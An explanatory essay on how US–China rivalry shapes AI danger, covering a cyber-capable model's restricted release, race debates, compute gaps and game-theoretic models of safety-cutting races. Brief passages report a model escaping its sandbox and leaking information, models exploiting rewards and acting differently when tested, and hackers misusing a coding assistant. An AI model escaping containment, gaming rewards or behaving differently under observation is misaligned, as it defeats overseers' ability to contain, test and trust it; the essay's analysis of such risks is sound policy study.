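# Geostrategic challenges in AI security: how competition between states shapes the danger from AI

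## What makes an AI danger geostrategic rather than technical?

AI security is the protection of people and states against serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI), whether through misuse, theft, accident, conflict or loss of control. Some of these dangers are technical because they come from how an AI system works, as when it pursues a goal its developers never intended. Others are geostrategic because they come from how states compete, arm, trade and bargain. These would remain even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted.

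People in the field draw the line in roughly the same place. In *AI and International Security* (2026), a paper from the American developer OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues treat the effect of AI on relations between nations as a separate subject. They distinguish it from making AI systems safe and widely available, which has been the focus of the large AI companies, and from particular uses of AI, such as cyberattacks, bioterrorism and autonomous weapons, which have been the focus of most public debate about national security. The word "safety" blurs the line because specialists use it in different senses. According to *Converging Risks* (2026), a study of AI and global security by the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, some use it for accidents in complex systems, others for defence against human attackers, and others for AI systems that slip out of control.

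### Some vocabulary

A trained AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. Some developers keep their weights secret and sell access over the internet. Others, including many Chinese laboratories, publish them, and anyone can download these open-weight models. Compute means the chips and data centres that train and run models. According to Pruet and colleagues, the largest models of early 2026 took more than ten billion times as much computing to build as the largest of 2010. AI is also unusually dual-use, meaning that it can serve both civilian and military or criminal ends. For example, a program that helps a bank find security flaws in its own systems will find the same flaws for a thief.

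Alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, explain why this is hard. Developers train models with rewards that only approximate what people want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to collect the reward. Good behaviour in training is also weak evidence of a system's goal, because many different goals would produce the same behaviour, and the difference may show only after release. The most advanced models can often detect when they are being tested, and sometimes act differently as a result.

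Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all such work; Rendall and colleagues suggest the gap could be as wide as the one between humans and fieldmice. They report that many experts expect AGI within a decade and a few think it has already arrived. These views differ partly because people define AGI in conflicting ways. The prospect of either technology affects relations between states because of what governments think the first country to build it would gain.

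### One model, three kinds of trouble

On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws. According to ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, some of this ability was a by-product of general improvement rather than deliberate training. The model found and repaired a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used media library. Just Security reports that Anthropic counted thousands of serious flaws in all, including some in every major operating system.

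An AI model can be faulty. Mythos Preview, for example, broke out of a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it, and leaked information to the open internet. This is a technical problem because it would exist even in a world with a single government. Engineers have to solve it with better training, stronger containment and tests that catch the behaviour in time.

An AI that works as intended can also be dangerous if the person using it means harm. For this reason, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public and gave access to about a dozen large companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, for defensive work under a programme named Project Glasswing. In 2025, Chinese state-sponsored hackers had already used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to attack about 30 organisations, though Just Security notes that they used fairly crude hacking tools and got into only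 a handful. Another case followed in September 2026. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic described a Chinese-speaking group that had used Claude to find several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. Anthropic identified two of its members as undergraduates at a university in Hunan.

Misuse of AI is hard to classify as either technical or geostrategic. If someone uses a chatbot to defraud their neighbours, that is a matter for the local police. The same fraud becomes a geostrategic problem when the perpetrator works for a foreign state, or operates from a country whose government cannot or will not intervene.

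A model can frighten a rival even if it has no faults and only careful, well-meaning people use it. Chinese companies had no place in Project Glasswing, yet Chinese banks, power companies and hospitals run much of the same software that Mythos was searching for flaws. China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC, translated by ChinaTalk, explained that the project's members would learn of flaws and repair them quickly, while Chinese firms would have to find the same flaws themselves and stay exposed for longer. So a defensive programme left China's defenders relatively worse off, without any hostile intent.

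The response came within three months, when Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese cybersecurity company 360, told a Beijing conference in June that a weapon of this kind "cannot be held only by others". AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Zhou warned of "one-way transparency", meaning that Americans could see into Chinese systems but the Chinese could not see into American ones. Zhou then unveiled a tool billed as China's version of Mythos. *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) reports that Zhou called the American model a "cyber nuclear weapon". Zhou sells security software, which gives him a reason to exaggerate. 360 said its tool had found 3,432 flaws, and Chinese authorities had confirmed 105 of them.

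Officials with nothing to sell were also worried. In September China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Mythos and an OpenAI model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in what hackers can do. Martin notes that Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China. A month earlier, The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*, relaying a Bloomberg report, had described officials in Beijing drafting sanctions and other measures in case Washington moved first. They were worried about the capability and who held it. Better engineering would not have eased that worry, and a more dependable Mythos would presumably have increased it. International relations scholars call this a security dilemma, in which what one state does to be safer makes another less safe.

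### Accidents, misuse and structure

The best-known attempt to sort these cases, *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), starts from the two categories that were then standard. Accident risks involve AI systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. Misuse risks involve people who use AI unethically, most clearly when they intend harm. Both categories focus attention on the last step before the harm, and so on one person or machine that somebody should have stopped.

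Zwetsloot and Dafoe add structural risk, which comes from the incentives around a technology. By their test, a cause is structural if changing the behaviour of any single person or firm would leave the level of danger about the same. They suggest that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set it off. Their historical example is the railways of 1914. The trains ran as their builders intended and nobody misused them, but on one prominent reading of the First World War, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise fast and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war. Historians still dispute how much the timetables mattered.

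AI and competition between states affect each other. If AI made hidden missiles and submarines easier to find, a government might fear losing its ability to answer a nuclear attack and escalate early in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting. Competition can also change how people build and use AI. Robert Work, who had recently served as US deputy secretary of defence, thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed".

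The categories can overlap in real cases, as an example from Zwetsloot and Dafoe shows. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, which would make the death simply an accident. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. They feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors', and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. The death therefore involved a technical failure, a reckless human choice, and commercial rivalry that encouraged that choice.

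Negligence of this sort does not clearly fit any category in the scheme. In the discussion under a forum post, *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one participant placed negligent disasters between accidents and misuse. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah answered that "accident" often does assign blame, as it did to Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. This is a real hazard of the term, because anyone who cuts corners can blame the structure. The scheme works better as a list of causes that can combine in a single event than as a way to assign each event to one category.

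*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) scores six kinds of AI catastrophe on seven dimensions. It classes cyberattack as intentional and first-order, meaning that the harm comes from the use of the AI itself, though what harm follows depends on the target. It classes geopolitical risk as unintentional and second-order, because the race to develop AI raises tension, which then leads to war. Chin names no specific trigger for the war, because almost any incident might start it, and concludes that the remedies lie more in diplomacy than in how companies build models. The scores are one researcher's judgement and include no probabilities. Classing geopolitical risk as unintentional also seems too simple, because a government that bombed a rival's data centre to stop it from pulling ahead would intend the strike, even if it had never wanted the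 rivalry.

A danger can be structural without being geostrategic. The pressure on Uber's engineers, for example, had nothing to do with foreign policy. A country with competent regulators and courts can deal with such pressure through regulation and liability law. But as Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out, no higher authority can impose a rule on all countries at once. This is the main reason to treat geostrategic dangers separately.

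### The main actors

The United States and China lead in AI, and most of the danger between states involves them. Companies, rather than either government, build the most advanced models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot in China, and they answer to customers and investors as well as to governments. Pruet and colleagues think it plausible that private spending on advanced AI now exceeds the military research budget of nearly every country. Middle powers mostly depend on what these companies and their governments allow. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend exports of a less powerful version of Mythos. According to AsiaOne, the order covered every destination and all foreign nationals, so allies lost access along with rivals. Criminal and terrorist groups are also a concern because they may not need to build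 anything themselves. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, AI researcher Dan Hendrycks says the main worry about models like Mythos is how much easier they make it for non-state groups to take down power plants and water systems. By mid-September, though, Martin reported record numbers of disclosed flaws without a matching rise in attacks.

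### Rivalry, diffusion and gaps in governance

The geostrategic problems fall into three groups. Rivalry gives states and companies reasons to hurry. Diffusion is the spread of a capability from those who first have it to other states, companies and individuals. Gaps in governance occur where no law or treaty covers a danger, or where nobody can enforce the one that does.

Rivalry between states speeds the spread of AI capabilities. A state that feels exposed wants the capability for itself, and it can build it, steal it, or distill it by training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. American officials suspect Chinese firms of distilling American models. Competition for influence also spreads capabilities. Analysts quoted by Martin see China's support for open-weight models partly as a way to spread Chinese technology and shape technical standards abroad. OODA Loop's *Chinese Cybersecurity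 Firm's AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos* reports that Anthropic's chief executive suggested open-source and Chinese developers could match Mythos within six to twelve months. It also reports that 360 was already claiming about 1,000 newly found flaws soon after Anthropic's announcement. Mythos therefore probably didn't prompt 360's work, though it gave Zhou a powerful argument for the tool.

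Diffusion, in turn, creates gaps in governance. While only one company has a capability, a government can regulate it through an order to that company, as Washington did in June. Such an order doesn't cover a comparable tool in Beijing, and no authority can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Older treaties offer little help because, the Federation of American Scientists argues, governments wrote them for dangers such as nuclear and chemical weapons, which were physically bounded and comparatively well understood. Newer rules are often not binding. The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities* describes the US response to this class of model as a voluntary 30-day review that officials weakened before it was signed. China's revised AI governance framework of September 2026 is guidance without the force of law.

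Outsiders can count missiles, but they have great difficulty judging what an AI system can do or whether its owner is keeping a promise about it. This uncertainty sharpens the rivalry, because a government that cannot check has reason to assume the worst. In a crisis, its beliefs about a rival's AI may matter more than how well that AI performs. The cautious response to such a belief is to move faster, which adds to the technical danger because haste is bad for engineering. Rendall and colleagues warn that a race to AGI would push both sides to skimp on safety, and that people could lose control of the systems altogether, in addition to the usual arms-race dangers of defeat and war.

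Efforts to weaken one part of this cycle can strengthen another. Anthropic slowed diffusion by keeping Mythos from the public, but Chinese analysts and officials objected to that exclusion. Still, no step in the cycle is inevitable. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited Soviet and American missile defences, and the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In their account, governments agreed to both once leaders saw that they shared the risk, even though the parties to the missile treaty were declared rivals.

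## Are the United States and China in an AI race?

The answer depends on what each country is trying to reach first. When American politicians speak of an AI race, they often mean a race to AGI or superintelligence, but they also use the term for competition to equip the armed forces with AI, use it across the economy, and sell it abroad. A country can lead in one of these contests while trailing in another.

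Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, and Jim Mitre of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, count five races in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*. The first is to build AGI. The next three are to bring AI into military and intelligence work, to spread it through the economy, and to supply the chips, data centres and technical standards that other countries use. The fifth, which they want both countries to avoid, is a race to the bottom in which both sides cut corners on safety. They give the United States a narrow lead in the race to AGI and a less secure position in the next three. The Pentagon buys new technology slowly, China installs more industrial robots than any other country, and American firms invest mostly in wealthy countries, which leaves much of Africa, Asia and Latin America to Chinese suppliers.

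Only AGI looks like a finish line for an AI race, and some doubt even that. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin argues that AI improves continuously and no single threshold would give a country lasting power. Graylin, who spent 35 years building technology businesses in China for American companies, adds that two competitors with different goals are not really racing. Turbov (2026) describes how the two countries' goals differ, with Washington judging leadership by computing power, stock market value and the test scores of the best models, and Beijing by how widely and deeply China uses AI.

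### Is it an arms race?

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), the defence analyst Paul Scharre argues that the United States and China are not in an AI arms race. He uses a test that Michael Wallace proposed in 1979, under which states are in an arms race when their military spending grows abnormally fast at the same time, and military competition between them, rather than domestic politics, drives the growth. The states must also be roughly comparable in strength and have closely connected foreign and defence policies. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at above 10 per cent, sometimes reaching 20 or 25. The classic examples are the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War and the nuclear race between the United States and the Soviet Union.

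Scharre accepts that the United States and China arguably meet the conditions for an arms race about strength and connected policies, but military spending on AI is too small to meet the condition about money. By one independent estimate, the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, or about 0.7 per cent of a budget of more than $700 billion. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at roughly 1 per cent and called the contest an "adoption competition". He also objects to the word "arms" because AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, and its civilian uses may bring the largest gains in national power.

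Scharre is right on Wallace's terms, but this argument has a gap, since 0.7 per cent is a share of the budget and Wallace's test is about growth. Military spending on AI has grown fast from its small base. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Pentagon's request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, which is about 31 per cent a year. But Wallace meant military spending as a whole, and an extra billion dollars over three years barely changes a budget of $700 billion.

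Most of the money, though, is private. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a congressional committee that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, almost as much as the whole defence budget in Scharre's comparison. Scharre replies that private companies mostly don't buy weapons, so their spending is further evidence against an *arms* race. That settles whether "arms race" is the right term, but it shouldn't reassure anyone worried about AGI, which companies would probably build first and armed forces adopt later. Scharre doesn't think the competition is safe either, and prefers to call it a "security dilemma", which can leave both sides worse off without any surge in military budgets.

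### What Washington says and does

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The recommendation had little immediate effect. Early the next year, Katzke and Futerman (2025) noted in *The Manhattan Trap* that most policymakers in Washington still wanted a general technological lead over China rather than a race to superintelligence.

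The language has since become much more emphatic. One of President Trump's first acts on returning to office was to sign an order on sustaining America's "global AI dominance", according to Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*. In July 2025 the administration published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, whose first line says the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Both parties talk this way. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the Republican Ted Cruz said America had to beat China in the AI race and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has drawn the most explicit conclusion. Lawfare quotes him as saying that in military AI "speed wins", and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those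 of "imperfect alignment".

The administration's decisions to allow chip sales to China are hard to reconcile with a race to AGI. In 2025 it let Nvidia resume selling China the H20, which Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier export controls, and it later agreed to allow sales of the much stronger H200 under certain conditions. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s, delivered in 2026, would give China more AI computing power than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029. A government convinced that AGI would decide the balance of power would probably not let its rival buy that much computing power. Rendall and colleagues see the looser controls as a sign that Washington has not consistently treated AI development as a race.

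The sales make more sense if the race is for world markets. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that America would be winning if 80 per cent of the world used its technology. He preferred that Chinese AI systems run on American chips, because a complete ban would push China to make its own. Another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". Transformer contrasts the two advisers with officials under President Biden, whose administration also said it was racing China. Many of those officials thought AGI might arrive soon and give the first country to build it lasting dominance, so they used chip controls to hold China back.

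*Against racing to AGI* (2025), by two of Rendall's co-authors, doubts that states are racing to AGI at all. Rendall and colleagues add that neither the United States nor China has yet imposed secrecy and technology controls like those of the nuclear arms race. Companies may still be racing to AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the real competitors are mostly American firms, competing with each other.

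### What Beijing says and does

American fears of losing to China date from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. It was not a plan for superintelligence. Transformer finds no reference to AGI or superintelligence in the AI+ Initiative, the most comprehensive statement of China's current strategy. The initiative is about bringing AI into existing industries and coping with an ageing population. In the five-year plan of March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at AGI and care more about cheap and efficient models, wide adoption, and robots.

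The story of a Chinese sprint to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", according to Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who has written on AI races since 2018 and whom Rendall and colleagues quote. He and three colleagues then traced how American technology companies had used the story, and the Transformer article, by one of those colleagues, gives examples. In 2017, according to the *New Yorker*, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that keeping up would take billions of dollars of public money. One official later decided that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models warned that it would let China take the lead. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission on the AI Action Plan,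 and cited the need to beat China as a reason to relax copyright rules.

This is good evidence about who spread the story but weaker evidence about whether it is true, because a company that profits from fear of China can still be right about China. Beijing's conduct is more informative. Transformer points out that the government has made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state programme to build AGI would need. Beijing has even made Chinese companies get approval before buying H200 chips. In spring 2026 Graylin reported, based on remarks by US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick, that China had not yet bought any. A government in a hurry to reach AGI would presumably have bought as many as it could.

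Some evidence suggests that the two countries are racing. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu have said they want to build AGI, though they have far less money than their American rivals. Chan notes that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for both attack and defence. China could also have a secret programme that public documents don't reveal, although a large one would compete for chips that China is already short of.

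Chinese thinking may also be changing. Rendall and colleagues cite an NBC News report of October 2025 headlined *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence*, and the five-year plan published the following March mentions general AI. Neither shows that China has a programme to build superintelligence or has joined a race. If Beijing came to take superintelligence seriously, it might grow more cautious, but it might also decide that it must not let Washington build it first.

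### Who is ahead?

The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by a matter of months, but the gap in computing power is much wider. According to an article in Foreign Affairs, American firms control roughly 70 per cent of the world's AI compute, and Chinese firms control about 10 per cent.

Individual data centres show the same gap. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines one of China's largest, which Huawei runs at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye work for Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of such sites from satellite images of their cooling equipment, company disclosures and what is known about the chips. They found that Horinger has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and expect it to stay far behind until at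 least 2028.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip commonly used to compare computing capacity, and its power supply at 170 megawatts. Colossus 2 draws about 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Colossus 2 therefore has five to six times the power but about 14 times the computing capacity, or roughly two and a half times as much computing per megawatt. Huawei's chips are less efficient than Nvidia's, and Huawei makes far fewer. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia.

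The comparison is less lopsided than it looks, for two reasons. First, China has a bigger site than Horinger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes this site in Inner Mongolia, possibly used by TikTok's owner, ByteDance, with the equivalent of 123,000 H100s. That is only about a tenth of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI expects it to triple by the third quarter of 2027. Second, Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), from the Russian site ServerNews, cites a *South China Morning Post* report that put the amount for 2026 at the equivalent of about a million H100s, or a dozen Horingers. However, a foreign government can cut off rented capacity.

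China has a large advantage in electricity. Chan reports that China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, and that over four years it built as much capacity as the entire American grid has. American developers increasingly complain that they cannot get enough power. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) suggests that cheap and plentiful power could help China narrow the gap. For now, it mostly lets Chinese firms run less efficient chips, and a shortage of chips limits them more than power does.

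China does better in the other contests. Graylin reports that it accounts for 54 per cent of the world's industrial robot installations, and Chan notes that developers on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, have downloaded Chinese models more often than American ones. But the United States has a large lead in computing power, which matters most for a race to AGI, and it is not clear that the Chinese government has entered that race.

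### Can a mistaken belief in a race start one?

A government that wrongly believes its rival is racing may spend more and restrict exports. The rival, seeing only the spending and the restrictions, may respond in kind. Each side can then cite the other's behaviour as proof that it was right. Scharre gives a precedent from the First World War, when Germany developed chemical weapons partly out of fear of French work on poison gas. Both sides gained a weapon that caused great suffering and gave neither much advantage.

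In 2018, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Stephen Cave warned that talk of an AI race carries its own risks, apart from those of an actual race (cited in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, 2019). Rendall and colleagues now fear that China may feel compelled to race if the American story of a race takes hold. There is a little direct evidence for this. At a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, just as the AI Action Plan came out, a Chinese participant said that the plan's opening line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures.

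Chips are the clearest case so far. Chan says two rounds of American controls, one under the first Trump administration and the other in 2022 and 2023, sent "shockwaves" through the Chinese government and pushed it into what Chan calls a Manhattan Project-like effort to make its own chips. Nvidia had at least 90 per cent of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese suppliers had nearly 41 per cent. American policy sped up an existing effort, since Beijing had set out in 2014 to lead every major part of the chip industry by 2030. China also wants to escape dependence on the United States, which would make sense even if nobody believed in AGI.

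Believing in a race can therefore make one more likely, though so far it has done this for chips and not, on the public evidence, for superintelligence. If Washington instead assumed that Beijing would never begin a serious AGI programme, and Beijing did, American officials would have to respond late and in alarm, which would be poor conditions for making decisions about safety. Watching how China uses its scarce chips would guard against both errors better than repeating that there is, or is not, a race.

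## How can rivalry push careful states into taking risks?

Two governments that both want safe AI can still end up in a dangerous race, even if neither is mistaken about the other's wishes. Political scientist Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) gives the standard explanation. No authority stands above states to enforce their agreements, so a state that holds back has nobody to turn to if its rival does not. States also face the security dilemma, in which much of what protects one state threatens another, as seen in Beijing's reaction to Project Glasswing. Britain, for example, needed its navy to keep shipping lanes open, but that navy could also raid coasts and cut off other countries' trade, whatever the British intended.

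How officials describe their options can make matters worse. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared the results if Britain built a line, if Russia did, and if both did, and favoured building. He never mentioned the possibility that neither would build. The same possibility is missing from the common argument that China will build superintelligence if America doesn't.

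### A game between two states

Suppose two states each decide whether to develop AI carefully or to race. The table gives the value of each outcome to the first state, and the game is the same for the second state. The numbers are invented.

| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State is careful | 4 | 0 |
| State races | 3 | 2 |

Each state would rather be careful if its rival is careful, since caution is then worth 4 and racing 3, but it has to choose without knowing what the rival will do. If the chance that the rival is careful is *p*, caution is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Caution is therefore better only if *p* is more than two thirds. A state that thinks its rival will probably be careful can still do better by racing. If it puts the chance at 60 per cent, for example, racing is worth 2.6 and caution 2.4. If the rival reasons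 in the same way, both race and each gets 2, when each could have had 4. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, or a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can trap a stag only if none of them runs off after a rabbit.

Now suppose that racing against a careful rival is worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the winner would dominate the world. Racing then earns 2 + 3*p*, which is more than the 4*p* from being careful, whatever the value of *p*. Each state races even if it is certain that the other will be careful, and both again end up with 2. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Trust alone cannot solve it, but a penalty for cheating or the prospect of playing the game repeatedly might. Much of the argument about an AI race is about whether racing against a careful rival is worth more or less than the 4 each state gets when both are careful.

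Jervis thought that the fear of being exploited, the 0 in the table, did most to drive the dilemma. If that payoff were 1, a state would need only a better than even chance that its rival was careful for care to be the better choice. Countries that can survive being cheated can wait and see. When Americans argued over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the country would be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain.

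### How much safety will the leader give up?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) replaces the choice between caution and racing with a sliding scale. Each team in the model has a capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum called µ. It then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. At a safety level of 0.7, for example, the chance of disaster is 30 per cent.

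A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. A team with enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, much like those who said "Better dead than Red" in the Cold War. Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

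Suppose two teams with enmity of 1 know each other's capability, which is 1.5 for the stronger team and 1.1 for the weaker. The weaker team has nothing to lose by dropping its precautions, because defeat is as bad for it as disaster, so its score can reach 1.1. The stronger team has to stay above that, which limits its safety level to 0.4, the size of its lead. It wins, with a 60 per cent chance of disaster. If enmity were 0.5, the same lead would allow a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster would be 20 per cent.

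Armstrong and colleagues derive formulas for the average risk over all possible capabilities. The table shows the chance of disaster for a few cases.

| | Teams know nobody's capability, even their own | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
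| Two teams, enmity 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams makes the race safer, while more teams usually make it more dangerous. The danger also grows when teams differ less in skill, because they then gain more by taking risks. But if skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability, extra teams reduce the risk, because the winner is likely to be capable enough to win without cutting corners.

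More surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know least. A team that sees a rival close behind has to cut its precautions to stay ahead, while a team that knows nothing has less to gain from cutting them. Better knowledge of a rival could prevent a race in the two-state game because proof that the rival is holding back makes caution safer. News that a rival is catching up has the opposite effect, because a cautious team is then more likely to lose its lead. Inspectors checking whether a country is holding back may well also learn how close it is to its rivals.

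### Is the prize worth the risk?

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* are already racing. In the RAND report *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) examine when a country would want to speed up at all. In their model, two countries each choose normal or accelerated development. The country that gets AGI first receives a benefit *A*, and the other receives a benefit *B*. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other country's chance falls to *x*. Acceleration also imposes a cost *c* on both countries, even if only one accelerates, to represent the added risk of misuse, war or loss of control.

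A country therefore gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), before subtracting the cost *c*, if it accelerates and its rival does not. If this gain is more than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, they are in a trust dilemma and could both hold back.

Suppose being first is worth 100 and being second 20, and a careful country has a 20 per cent chance of beating one that races. Racing then raises a country's chance of being first by 30 percentage points, a gain of 0.3 × 80, or 24. If *c*, the expected harm to each country when either races, is 10, both race. If *c* is 30, both can hold back, but only if each thinks the other is more than 80 per cent likely to do the same. In this model the threshold is always the gain divided by *c*, here 24/30. It is so high because a single racer exposes both countries to the whole risk, so holding back against a racer does not make a country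 any safer. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption matters. If a second racer added more than 24 to the expected harm, a country would do better to hold back even if the other was racing.

In a longer version of the game, AGI may or may not arrive in each round, and countries benefit from ordinary AI in the meantime. Even when the prize outweighs the risk, countries can still cooperate if careful development brings them large benefits along the way and AGI seems distant. Cooperation becomes harder to sustain as AGI seems closer. Each country can also threaten to race permanently if the other cheats once, but this only works if it can detect the cheating.

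In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, as some people say when they call for America to race, then the race would also be very dangerous. A rival would have good reason to attack the project before it succeeded. Loss of control would be catastrophic, because the system would be stronger than any army. It would also be more likely. Other states could keep up with gradual progress, so a decisive advantage requires a sudden jump in ability, which would leave little time to develop new methods of control. The few people in charge of the system would also have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens, and could destroy the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

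Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries would prefer to hold back together. In their illustration, each side scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer scores 2 and its careful rival 0. On these numbers, a state can expect to do better by holding back if there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a shorter version of the paper, argues more generally that the worse a race would be, the less sure a state needs to be of its rival's restraint to hold back itself.

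In another example from *The Manhattan Trap*, the United States believes that if it builds a superintelligence, there is a 10 per cent chance that it will lose control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad as losing control of its own. So it goes ahead. To hold back, it would have to be more than 90 per cent sure that China would do the same, a much stricter test than in the earlier example. Katzke and Futerman think that the other dangers of an American project change this answer. If the chances of war and a coup at home raised the project's total risk to 30 per cent, for instance, the United States would do better to hold back.

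The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Abraham and colleagues treat the size of the prize and the size of the risk as independent, and list this among the limits of their model. Katzke and Futerman say that the two rise together, which is persuasive for an advantage that arrives suddenly. Their assumption that states want security above all is less convincing. A government that wants dominance for its own sake would rather beat a careful rival than share restraint with it, so it is in a prisoner's dilemma after all. When the US government speaks of global dominance in AI, the Chinese government cannot easily tell whether it wants security or dominance for its own sake.

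More recent models also allow for restraint. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation. The results of such models depend on assumed payoffs, which nobody has measured.

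### Defeat, war and loss of control

The usual dangers of an arms race are defeat and war, and Rendall and colleagues add a third, loss of control of AI. Winning the race wouldn't protect a country from this third danger, and the winner might even be the country that caused the disaster.

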